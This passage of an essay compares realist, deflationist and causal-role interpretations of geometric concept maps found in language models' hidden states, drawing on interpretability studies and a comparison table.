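Researchers who accept the same measurements can still disagree about what they show. Wurgaft and colleagues take a realist view, describing the curves in the hidden states and in the outputs as "two images of the same underlying structure", namely the conceptual space in which the model reasons. Goodfire goes further, holding that this geometry mirrors the structure of the world. Karkada and colleagues are close to this view. They trace the geometry to word counts but also say that models use it in their computations.

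A deflationist treats the map as only a summary of behaviour unless there is reason to believe more. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the copying rule explains the answers in the random walks without the grid, even though the grid is present in the hidden states. Khan and colleagues' survey experiments support a stronger version, in which some maps summarise behaviour only within one answer format. Neither work extends the argument to all concepts. A deflationist who did so would have to explain why a map of a model's ratings partly predicted the side effects of steering in Bigelow and colleagues' stories. Overlap between the example sentences is one possible explanation.

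Lepori and colleagues judge representations by their causal role. They call a representation inert in a given context if a researcher can read it but it plays no part in the response, and deployable if it does play a part. It is flexibly deployable if it also works in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. Park and colleagues start from a related idea in philosophy, conceptual role semantics, which holds that a concept's meaning depends on its role in inference. On this view, a ring-shaped representation that never affects an answer isn't much of a concept, even if its shape is very regular.

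| Position | A compact map fits the choices | The hidden states contain a matching map | The internal map helps produce the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, on the evidence from steering |
| Deflationist | Accepts where the map predicts new answers | Accepts where measured, perhaps as a by-product | Doubts, if a simpler mechanism explains the answers |
| Causal role | Accepts | Accepts, but doesn't count it as enough | Requires it, and across several tasks |

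The causal-role standard seems the most useful of the three, since researchers can use it to decide what to measure next. But a strict version would also exclude a lot of human knowledge. Students who can solve an equation in class often fail to recognise the same problem in a shop, and few people would conclude that they have no concept of an equation. It is more reasonable to ask how many tasks a map is used for, and how varied they are, than to require that it be used for all of them.
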